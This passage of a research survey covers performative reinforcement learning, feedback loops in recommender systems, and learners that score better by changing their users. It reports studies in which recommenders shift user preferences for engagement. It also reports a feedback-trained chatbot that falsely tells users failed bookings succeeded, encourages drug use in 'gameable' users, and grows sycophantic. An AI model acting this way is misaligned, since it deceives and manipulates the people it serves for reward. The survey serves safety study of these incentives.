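The followers in those experiments adapt fully before the next round, whereas real users and drivers take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each round's environment as depending on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the developer keeps deploying the same policy π, the environment approaches a limit, which replaces M(π). A policy is stable if it is the best for its own limiting environment.

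Results from soon after launch can therefore mislead. Suppose the environment moves 15% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, and an old policy earns 7 per step. A new policy would earn 10 in the environment the old one left behind but only 4 in its own limiting environment, and its reward falls in proportion to how far the environment has moved. The new policy earns 9.1 after one round and 7.1 after four, so it looks better than the old one in a trial of up to four rounds. After five rounds it earns 6.7, and eventually it earns 4. A developer who then went back to the old policy might be misled again, because that policy would start in an environment adapted to the new one.

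Retraining every round has a similar flaw, since each new policy learns from an environment that earlier policies still influence. One remedy is to wait several rounds before retraining and use only the latest data. If the environment moves 15% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, it needs 29 rounds to cover 99% of the full distance, compared with 7 rounds at 50%. Rank and colleagues prove that waiting reduces the number of retrainings. They also prove that it reduces the penalty needed for convergence when the environment responds only weakly to the current policy, but waiting may take more rounds in total.

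Waiting also wastes the data from earlier rounds. Their method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, uses data from every round since the last update but takes more samples from the recent ones. This helps most when the environment changes slowly, because older samples are still nearly up to date.

They tested the three methods in a similar grid world with a single follower, whose new policy was a weighted average of a fresh response and its previous policy. They weighted the fresh response at 0.5 in one test and 0.15 in another. The mixed method settled fastest in both, although it retrained only every third round. The researchers measured each run's distance from its own average over the last ten rounds, after almost 12,000 deployments, so the comparison measures how quickly each method settled but not how good the final policy was.

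### Local and global stability

All these guarantees assume that the environment responds smoothly, but other agents who always choose their best response may switch abruptly. For predictors, Farina and Perdomo removed the smoothness assumption by mixing several models, and extended the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Mandal (2026) tried the same approach for policies in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* and found that it only partly works.

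The developer draws a policy at random from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy would have earned more on average across the environments the mixture induced. This definition is the counterpart of Farina and Perdomo's.

*Local stability* is a weaker condition. Let g(s) be the extra long-run reward from using an alternative policy π′ for one action in state s and then returning to the deployed policy π. The full gain from switching to π′ is the sum of g(s) over all states, weighted by how often π′ would visit each one. Local stability instead weights the sum by how often π visits each state, so it requires only that small changes to the policies bring no gain on average.

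Mandal proves that a simple algorithm achieves local stability however the environment responds, even if it jumps. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of each action according to its long-run reward, with larger adjustments in the states the policy visited more. A mixture of the T policies deployed so far has a local gap, meaning the most that such changes could gain, of at most

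(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A / 2T),

where A is the number of actions. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many deployments.

A locally stable mixture can be far from globally stable. Mandal's example, which the AI model Fable 5 generated, is a chain of stages that the agent must survive to collect any reward. At each stage it chooses between two actions, one safe and one that risks ending the run with nothing. Action 1 is always the safe one in version A of the environment, and action 2 is in version B. The environment always becomes whichever version the deployed policy does worse in.

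Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action has a survival rate of 80%. The mixture consists of two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning very slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. The first induces version B and the second version A, so each version occurs half the time.

| Policy, tested in the mixture's environments | Survival in A | Survival in B | Average |
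|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at every stage | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Action 1 at one stage, random elsewhere | 39% | 31% | 35% |
| Action 1 at every stage | 100% | 11% | 55% |

Changing one stage helps in version A exactly as much as it hurts in version B, so the mixture passes the local test. Changing all ten stages helps overall because survival rates multiply along the chain, and certain survival in A outweighs the losses in B. No other mixture avoids this problem, because every policy survives at most 35% of the time in the environment it induces, while at least one of "always 1" and "always 2" would survive an average of 55% of the time or more across the mixture's environments.

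However, if the developer deployed "always 1", the environment would switch to version B and the apparent improvement would disappear, with survival falling to 11%. Choosing at random is performatively optimal here, so the locally stable mixture loses almost nothing. The example proves that global stability can be impossible, but not that a locally stable mixture performs badly.

Global stability is approximately achievable if the transitions stay within a limited range. Let ε_P be the most that any policy can change the transition probabilities from a fixed reference, summed over next states. A variant of the algorithm that ignores how often each state occurs then reduces the global gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. The first term doesn't shrink with more deployments. With γ at 0.9 and ε_P at 0.01, it is 9, while the largest possible value is 10.

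The true floor may be much lower. Mandal proves that a gap of at least γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 here, can remain, but the proof covers only learners with limited data, up to about 8,300 sampled runs when there are 20 actions. A two-stage version of the survival chain gives a lower bound that holds for any amount of data, but it is proportional to ε_P² and so is even smaller.

If only the rewards respond to the policy, ε_P is zero and there is no floor, even if the rewards change abruptly. The difference from predictors therefore comes from the transitions. Farina and Perdomo's method needs a no-regret learner, and standard ones exist for predictors with convex losses. When transitions keep changing, achieving no regret is computationally hard, and it is also statistically hard if the learner sees only the results of its own actions. In a survival chain with a single stage, local and global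 stability coincide.

### How far the theory is from deployed systems

Most of these results are for *tabular* problems, which have few enough states and actions to list one by one. Even so, the guarantees can require an impractical number of deployments. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ at 0.9, the largest possible local gap is 100. Under Mandal's formula, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 takes about 6,900 deployed policies, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes about 690,000. The version that learns from samples also has to start runs from chosen states and actions in the induced environment. This is possible in a simulator, but a hospital can't put a patient into a chosen state. The analysis also doesn't cover people who adjust slowly, and so respond to the mixture as a whole instead of the policy drawn that day.

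In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) extend the tabular theory by describing each state-action pair with known features and assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their guarantees depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. However, the transitions must respond only weakly to changes in the policy, however large the penalty λ is, whereas in the tabular theory a larger λ can offset any sensitivity. Different occupancy measures must also produce clearly different feature totals, which is hard to satisfy with far fewer features than states.

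Large deployed systems usually represent their policies with neural networks, and none of these proofs holds for them. Mandal and colleagues warn that a stable policy might not exist with such general representations, and that standard policy-gradient methods might not reach one in a changing environment. Reaching a stable policy also does not guarantee a high reward, so *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) aims directly for the optimal policy.

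## Feedback loops in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which few items, out of thousands or millions, each user sees. Companies regularly retrain these systems on users' clicks, purchases and viewing, which creates two feedback loops. In the *data loop*, users' tastes stay the same, but the system records responses only to the items it chose to show. In the *preference loop*, seeing those items changes what users want.

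Both loops make the logs depend on the policy, but only the preference loop changes the environment itself. The data loop is more like the delivery robot that had never been to the basement, because the missing information exists and the system could collect it by showing other items.

### An item that never gets a second chance

In an invented example, a website can show each visitor either item A, which has a true click rate of 10%, or item B, which has a true click rate of 12%. The site first shows each item ten times. A gets two clicks and B gets none, so the site estimates their rates at 20% and 0%. From then on it always shows the item with the higher estimate. A's estimate falls towards 10% as more data arrive, but it can't reach zero, so the site never shows B again.

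After 10,000 more visits, the system predicts that about 10% of visitors will click on A, and about 10% do. Its predictions would look accurate in a test on the logs. But the system is wrong about B, which the logs barely cover, and as a result the site gets a sixth fewer clicks than it could have.

With ten showings each, there is an 18% chance that B gets no clicks and A gets at least one, which is enough to exclude B permanently. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the site keeps showing an overrated item and its estimated click rate soon falls toward the true rate. An underrated item gets no further showings, so the underestimate persists.

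The data loop can also make users seem more alike than they are. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) imagine one user who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to show both of them a drama, both rate it highly, so it shows them more dramas. Because it never collects their ratings of horror or science fiction, it wrongly infers that they have the same tastes.

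### Correcting the data loop

As a remedy, Krauth and colleagues propose estimating how users would respond to an item if the system's choices had not determined who saw it. In their causal diagram, past responses affect new recommendations only through the system's estimates of users' preferences. The operator has those estimates, so it can calculate how likely the system was to show each item to each user. It then weights each response by the inverse of that probability.

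Suppose a film site has 1,000 science-fiction fans, 30% of whom would click on a certain film if shown it, and 1,000 other users, 5% of whom would. The average click rate across all users would be 17.5%. The system shows the film to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and records 270 clicks from fans and 5 from the others. That is 275 clicks from 1,000 showings, or 27.5%, which overstates the film's popularity. Weighting corrects this by dividing each group's clicks by the fraction of the group that was shown the film. This gives 270/0.9 = 300 clicks for the fans and 5/0.1 = 50 for the others, a total of 350 from 2,000 users, or 17.5%.

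The correction fails if the system had no chance of showing an item, because the weight would be one divided by zero. Statisticians call the requirement for a non-zero chance *positivity*. Many real systems violate it, for example by never recommending the same item to a user twice. Krauth and colleagues extend their method to cases where each user had some chance of seeing each item at some point. They fill the gaps with responses from those times.

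Even the extended method can't correct the estimate for item B, because none of B's ten showings led to a click, and no weighting can change that. The site has to keep showing B occasionally. If it had shown B on 1% of the 10,000 visits, it would have about 12 clicks from 110 showings, which would raise B's estimate to roughly A's level.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. Krauth and colleagues also ran two other simulations. Corrected models predicted better than uncorrected ones in both, though models trained on randomly chosen items usually did better still. The correction made different users' recommendations less alike in the simulation based on real film ratings, but more alike in the other. Training on random items also made them more alike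 there, so similar recommendations do not always come from the feedback loop.

### When recommendations change tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a simple model of the preference loop. It represents a user's tastes as an arrow p of length 1 and an item as an arrow q of length 1. The user's affinity for the item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for the strongest dislike. Each time the user sees the item, their tastes become

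p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how easily the user is influenced. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and they move further when the item is closer to what they already love or hate.

When the system keeps showing the same item, the user's tastes converge to q if they liked it even slightly at first, and to −q if they disliked it even slightly. This happens because each showing multiplies the part of p that points along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to q unchanged. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio of the two parts, so the part along q comes to dominate. With η at 0.1, an initial affinity of 0.1 rises to 0.70 after 24 showings and above 0.99 after 50. A user with almost the same tastes who starts at −0.1 ends up close to −1.

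Learning what a user originally liked does little to help a system maximise affinity. In this example, the total shortfall from a perfect match is only about 18 points, however long the system runs, so any item the user mildly likes will do almost as well as the ideal one in the long run. If there are fewer items than users, the variety of tastes shrinks as users converge on the items they see, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They also prove that a random mix of suitable items can keep tastes close to their starting point, provided the starting tastes are known and users become less impressionable over time.

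Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender system designed as if users' tastes were fixed, when those tastes move towards whatever it shows. Wherever the system's estimate and the user's tastes settle, they match exactly, so the system no longer makes systematic errors. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the system has left its users unchanged.

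This is also why the causal correction doesn't repair the preference loop. The correction recovers how users would respond to items, but the system has already altered those users' tastes. Krauth and colleagues' causal diagram contains no path from recommendations to users' true preferences, and their method for filling gaps assumes that responses stay the same over time. If tastes have changed, the method mixes old tastes with new ones. They suggest adding a model of how preferences change. This could help the system keep up with its users, but it wouldn't reverse the changes or show how much the recommendations caused them.

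### When the loop amplifies and when boredom dampens it

In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, long-run tastes depend heavily on how strongly the system favours the items it currently rates highest. A version with two genres has a sharp threshold. Let a user's taste y run from −1 (only comedy) to +1 (only drama). Suppose drama's share of recommendations minus comedy's share is tanh(ay), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and a measures how strongly the system favours the genre it rates higher. Tastes move towards the mix on show, so they settle where

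y = tanh(ay).

If a is at most 1, the only solution is y = 0, and everyone ends up with balanced tastes. If a is 2, even a slight initial preference for drama grows to 0.96, and the system shows drama 98% of the time. The loop amplifies a preference when the preference tilts the recommendations by more than its own size. Weak targeting also changes tastes, since even a devoted comedy fan drifts to the middle.

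Boredom works in the opposite direction. Suppose users' clicks reflect their taste minus b times the recent mix of recommendations. Once taste matches the mix, the condition becomes y = tanh(a(1 − b)y). With a = 2, mild boredom (b = 0.25) weakens the concentration, but a preference for drama still grows to 0.86. Strong boredom (b = 0.6) lowers a(1 − b) to 0.8, and tastes return to balance. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, but they don't include boredom in their own model.

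Boredom can also reduce interest in the whole service. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the user's attention span. After each video, the attention span becomes half its old value plus the video's quality. If every video has quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the system switches to videos of quality 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1, then gradually to 0.5 as the attention span falls to 1. A measurement taken right after the switch would show only two thirds of the eventual loss.

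### Diversity in simulated markets

Some studies have found that recommender systems make each person's consumption more varied while making the population's consumption less varied. Researchers call this the *diversity paradox*. It can happen when everyone adds the same few bestsellers to their usual purchases.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, re-examined it with simulated users based on real records. One dataset covered 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 1,448 items, and the other covered 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists. They simulated two years of choices under each of eight recommender systems, retrained monthly. They also varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1. This rate is the probability that a user picks from the system's 20 recommendations instead of choosing independently.

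The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. At the end of the Last.fm simulations, individuals spread their listening much more evenly when adoption was higher. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was mild, but purchases across the population became more concentrated. Under one system, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%.

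Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain in individual diversity illusory because that diversity fell steadily over time in every simulation. But it fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. When the simulated users chose independently, 80% of the items they considered were either popular or ones they had bought before, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations. The way diversity is measured may also contribute. Most items appear only once in a short history, so purchases look evenly spread, while a longer history reveals the favourites even if habits haven't changed.

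Comparing simulations that differ only in adoption rate shows the recommender's effect more reliably. By that comparison, the gain on Last.fm holds within the model, but it doesn't necessarily reflect more exploration. The individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly people divide their attention among the items they consume, not how many items they try. The researchers found that SpectralCF's users on Last.fm had mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew.

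Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, asked whether generative recommenders, a newer kind of system, have the same problem. Traditional recommenders give every item its own identifier and score items directly. Generative recommenders describe each item with a short sequence of codes, roughly from broad to specific, and produce recommendations one code at a time, much as a language model produces text. The researchers tested two systems of each kind on Amazon data, with 4,905 simulated users for office products and 19,412 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, the system showed every user five items, a language model playing the user picked one, and the researchers retrained the system on the results.

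In the table, overlap is the average similarity between two users' lists in the last round. Two five-item lists that share one item have a similarity of 0.11.

| System | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
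| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec had the highest overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems' recommendations ended up more concentrated on a few items than either traditional system's. The generative systems' recommendations were more concentrated from the start, though, and the traditional systems changed more. The variety of fine-grained product categories in OneRec's toy recommendations, measured by entropy, stayed about 50% above its first-round level, so feedback doesn't always narrow what users see.

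TIGER's codes showed a less visible kind of narrowing. On office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last, although the most specific codes remained fairly varied. Larger models may narrow less. On toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 233 of its 256 most specific codes at the end, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 70.

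### How much depends on the simulated user

Neither simulation lets bored users close the app or search for something else. Barlacchi and colleagues fixed the number of purchases using the real records, and Yang and colleagues' users had to pick one of the five items on offer, even if none appealed. Every list therefore got a positive response. This probably makes the loop stronger than it would be in a real system, which would lose data and revenue when its recommendations became dull.

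Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, and they ran each configuration only once. They recommend using the results to compare systems, not to estimate how much real users' exposure would narrow. Even the results of a comparison could change with different users, because a system that does well with users who always accept something might do badly with users who often refuse. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the model of how people choose significantly altered predictions about diversity.

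Both simulations also mix the two loops. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, users remember their recent choices and revise their profiles every five rounds, while the system retrains on a sample it selected itself. Rerunning the simulation with the users' memories and profiles frozen would isolate the data loop. The difference between the two runs would measure how much the changes in users add to the effect, at least for these simulated users.

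### Experiments on real users

Experiments have found that recommendations affect political opinion much less than talk of "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" suggests. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an interface that imitated YouTube. Recommendations manipulated to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes had limited effects on political opinions. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before completing a survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

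With so many participants, the results are strong evidence against a large average shift in opinion after one short session. They are much weaker evidence about slow change. Suppose that in Dean and Morgenstern's model η is 0.001 and the user's initial affinity for some kind of video is 0.5. Five videos would raise it to 0.502, which no survey could detect. Five a day for a year would raise it to 0.96. The calculation isn't evidence that such drift happens, since the model leaves out boredom, forgetting and everything else in the user's life. But a null result after 23 minutes is compatible with both this drift and no effect, and recruiting more participants for equally short sessions wouldn't distinguish the two.

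An average can also hide a strong effect on a small group. Recommendations might change more than political opinion. Someone could develop a taste for angry political videos without changing their mind about any policy, and the preference loop depends on that taste. The experiments tested only half of the loop, the effect of recommendations on people. They didn't follow a system through months of retraining on data from the people it had influenced.

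Hostility in a feed may affect users more than the feed's political slant. One experiment re-ranked users' feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign to change how much partisan hostility they saw. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre España said that changing people's exposure to hostility had a measurable effect, whereas changing only their ideological exposure often does little. The expert also warned that the effects were short-term and that the campaign may have magnified them. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, both Democrats and Republicans who saw more hostile posts felt more anger and sadness. Participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, so training a system to maximise either could lead it to restore the hostile posts.

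## Learners that score better by changing their users

A recommender can change its users' tastes by accident, without improving its score. But if the changed users are easier to predict, training may favour versions of the system that change them. Suppose a news site has equal numbers of habitual and curious readers. Its model correctly predicts 90% of clicks by habitual readers and 60% of clicks by curious ones, an overall accuracy of 75%. If half the curious readers leave, accuracy rises to 80%, although the model predicts neither group any better.

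*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The news site's owner, however, wanted the system to learn about its users, and it steered them instead. The owner can't tell from the accuracy score which of the two happened.

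### Incentives that stay hidden until the algorithm changes

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. On the news site, the incentive to drive curious readers away is present whatever algorithm the site uses. It stays hidden from a model that learns only from its error on the current click, because the current reader has already arrived and the model can't replace them with an easier one.

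Changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the score stays the same. Researchers built two simple tests to detect this.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. On any single step, the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average total loss of 2. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the loss on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because the first number's randomness is already fixed at each step and the slope of the loss pulls both guesses towards 0.

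The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so only the present reward should matter and the intended behaviour is to always defect. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to change the environment in a way that increases reward later. An agent that always defects averages a reward of −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

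### What population-based training selects

*Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues used it as an outer loop around the short-sighted learners. They ranked the learners by the same loss or reward as before, measured on the last step of each interval.

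On that last step, a learner that has been cooperating typically scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −½. In the prediction test, the manipulative guesser's loss is 1.25 and the honest one's is 2. The outer loop therefore copies the learners that changed their environment, although each learner's own updates still push it toward the opposite behavior. Learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop, but they often failed both with it when populations were large and intervals short. Larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000) are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and shorter intervals make selection more frequent.

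Selection worked even when the interval was a single step. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the algorithm copies it. On its next move, it faces its own earlier defection and earns −½. Its copy does the same a step later, and over the next few rounds the algorithm replaces both with cooperators. This works without any learner planning ahead, because learners that are cooperating now were probably cooperating a moment ago, and that earlier move raises their present score.

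An agent can pick up this correlation without a population. A Q-learning agent keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Since it tends to repeat itself, its averages come mostly from defecting after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. But the researchers had started each agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad defection, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

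### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Cooperating still lowers an agent's own reward by ½, but the resulting gain of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. Defectors then score better than cooperators on average, so selection favours them. This requires more learners than steps in an interval. Otherwise, a learner could improve a copy and return to it before the next round of selection.

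In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time in either test.

Swapping failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users visit more often if the top article interests them, and seeing a topic always increases their interest in it. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Compared with ordinary training, selection raised accuracy sooner, changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. Only fairly accurate recommenders showed the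 extra shift; below 60% accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users less than those trained without it.

All 20 copies began with the same users, but each audience soon developed differently, so a recommender moved to another copy had users it had not learned to serve. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning. With selection, it made no significant difference to how far or how fast users changed. A company that tried swapping would also have to divide its users into groups that don't influence one another, which is difficult when users share articles with friends.

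The simulation shows that a training method can increase an effect the simulation's designers built in, but it doesn't measure how large that effect is among real readers.

### Estimating the shift before deployment

A developer can try to predict how a recommender would change its users and penalise the change, instead of hiding the incentive to change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and an assumed *choice model* converts these into the probability of choosing each item on offer. To test a new recommender, the developer lets it pick a list, samples a choice from the network, and adds both to the user's history. Repeating these steps forecasts how the user's preferences would develop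 under the new recommender before it is deployed.

The developer then needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. The researchers name a few "safe shifts" they are willing to trust, without trying to define a good change, and measure how far the forecast departs from them. The two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the "natural" preferences they would develop under a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. If a user picks an item worth 8 to them now that would have been worth 2 under the baseline preferences, the gap of 6 counts against the recommender. The penalised training objective adds an item's value under current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights.

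They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The table gives each recommender's total value per user over a simulated run.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
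| Long-horizon, penalised, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made their choices easier to predict. Judged by the users' original preferences, what they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. A recommender should be expected to do better on measures it was trained to raise, so the more useful result is that training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the true users.

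The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a total of 7.2 on the three measures for an unpenalised recommender trained inside it, but the true total was 3.4. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a developer could have used it to choose between them but not to confirm that one was harmless.

The method also depends heavily on the logs, because the network has to extrapolate to histories that the new recommender will produce but its predecessors didn't. Carroll and colleagues trained it on 7,500 short histories collected under a mixture of policies, and they expect real users to require much more, and more varied, data. The method also assumes a model of how users choose. The estimates held up when the researchers made this model somewhat wrong, and its errors made the predictions of users' choices worse. A company can check those predictions against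 the choices it observes, but it can't check the inferred preferences themselves.

Initial preferences can also be a misleading baseline, because penalising every departure from them gives the recommender a reason to keep users as they are, even when they would have changed their minds for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from removing the recommender's incentive to change users, which leaves users free to change through argument or experience.

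### Whose preferences count

Even a perfect forecast of how the user will change would not settle which version of the user should judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates a showing at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores each showing by Bob's preferences at the time, n showings are worth −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100(n − 2). The total is zero after two showings and positive from the third, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

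Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse, because showing him conspiracy content even once could change his preferences enough that he would approve of having seen it. Judging by his initial preferences protects him in this case. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back if he later stopped believing and asked it to stop.

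The calculation can't show which version of Bob is right, because the same numbers could describe a student who dislikes classical music until a teacher makes them listen to it, which many people would call education. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be of much use. Their most cautious proposal allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. Developers therefore have to make a moral judgement about which influences are legitimate, even if they have better data on users.

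### Language models trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and these too reward whatever produces approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. They then retrained it repeatedly, with new conversations and ratings in each round.

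Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead gave better ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

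The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This can happen with so few gameable users because a model that can tell users apart can exploit some without losing reward from the rest. For the same reason, the harm is hard to detect from average behaviour. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

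The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding conventional safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

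The researchers simulated all the users in this experiment and chose how the gameable ones would respond. In most of the results, the model exploited a weakness the user already had. The advice on harmful habits comes closest to auto-induced shift, because there the model changed what users did and was rewarded for the consequences.

### When the model can't tell users apart

Later work has qualified the finding about targeting. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give emotional support to simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model could not see what each user wanted, and the opening message gave little indication of it. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were at fault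 in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

The original model told about 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points for everyone. The models could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but they told more people in both groups that they were not in the wrong. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. Approval of at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request.

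When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model again targeted its flattery. It cleared at least 96% of writers who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the rest. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model flatters the users who reward flattery if it can identify them, and otherwise flatters everyone somewhat more. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more information with which to identify those users.

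Zhang and colleagues also found that standard sycophancy and empathy tests did not detect the change. Among six usable public models trained for empathy, five were more likely than their base models to tell at-fault writers who had asked for honesty that they were not at fault. However, those models also differed from their base models in other ways. The controlled experiments used simulated users and mostly one family of models.

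*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the model. People who trust a model more may use it more and rate it more favourably, which would train later models to be more sycophantic. Nobody has yet followed real users through several rounds of such training to measure how much the users change.

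### What short-sighted objectives remove

If changing users increases a system's reward only later, a developer could train the system to ignore later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method that scores each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be. The overseer can look ahead, but what actually happens afterwards does not affect the step's score.

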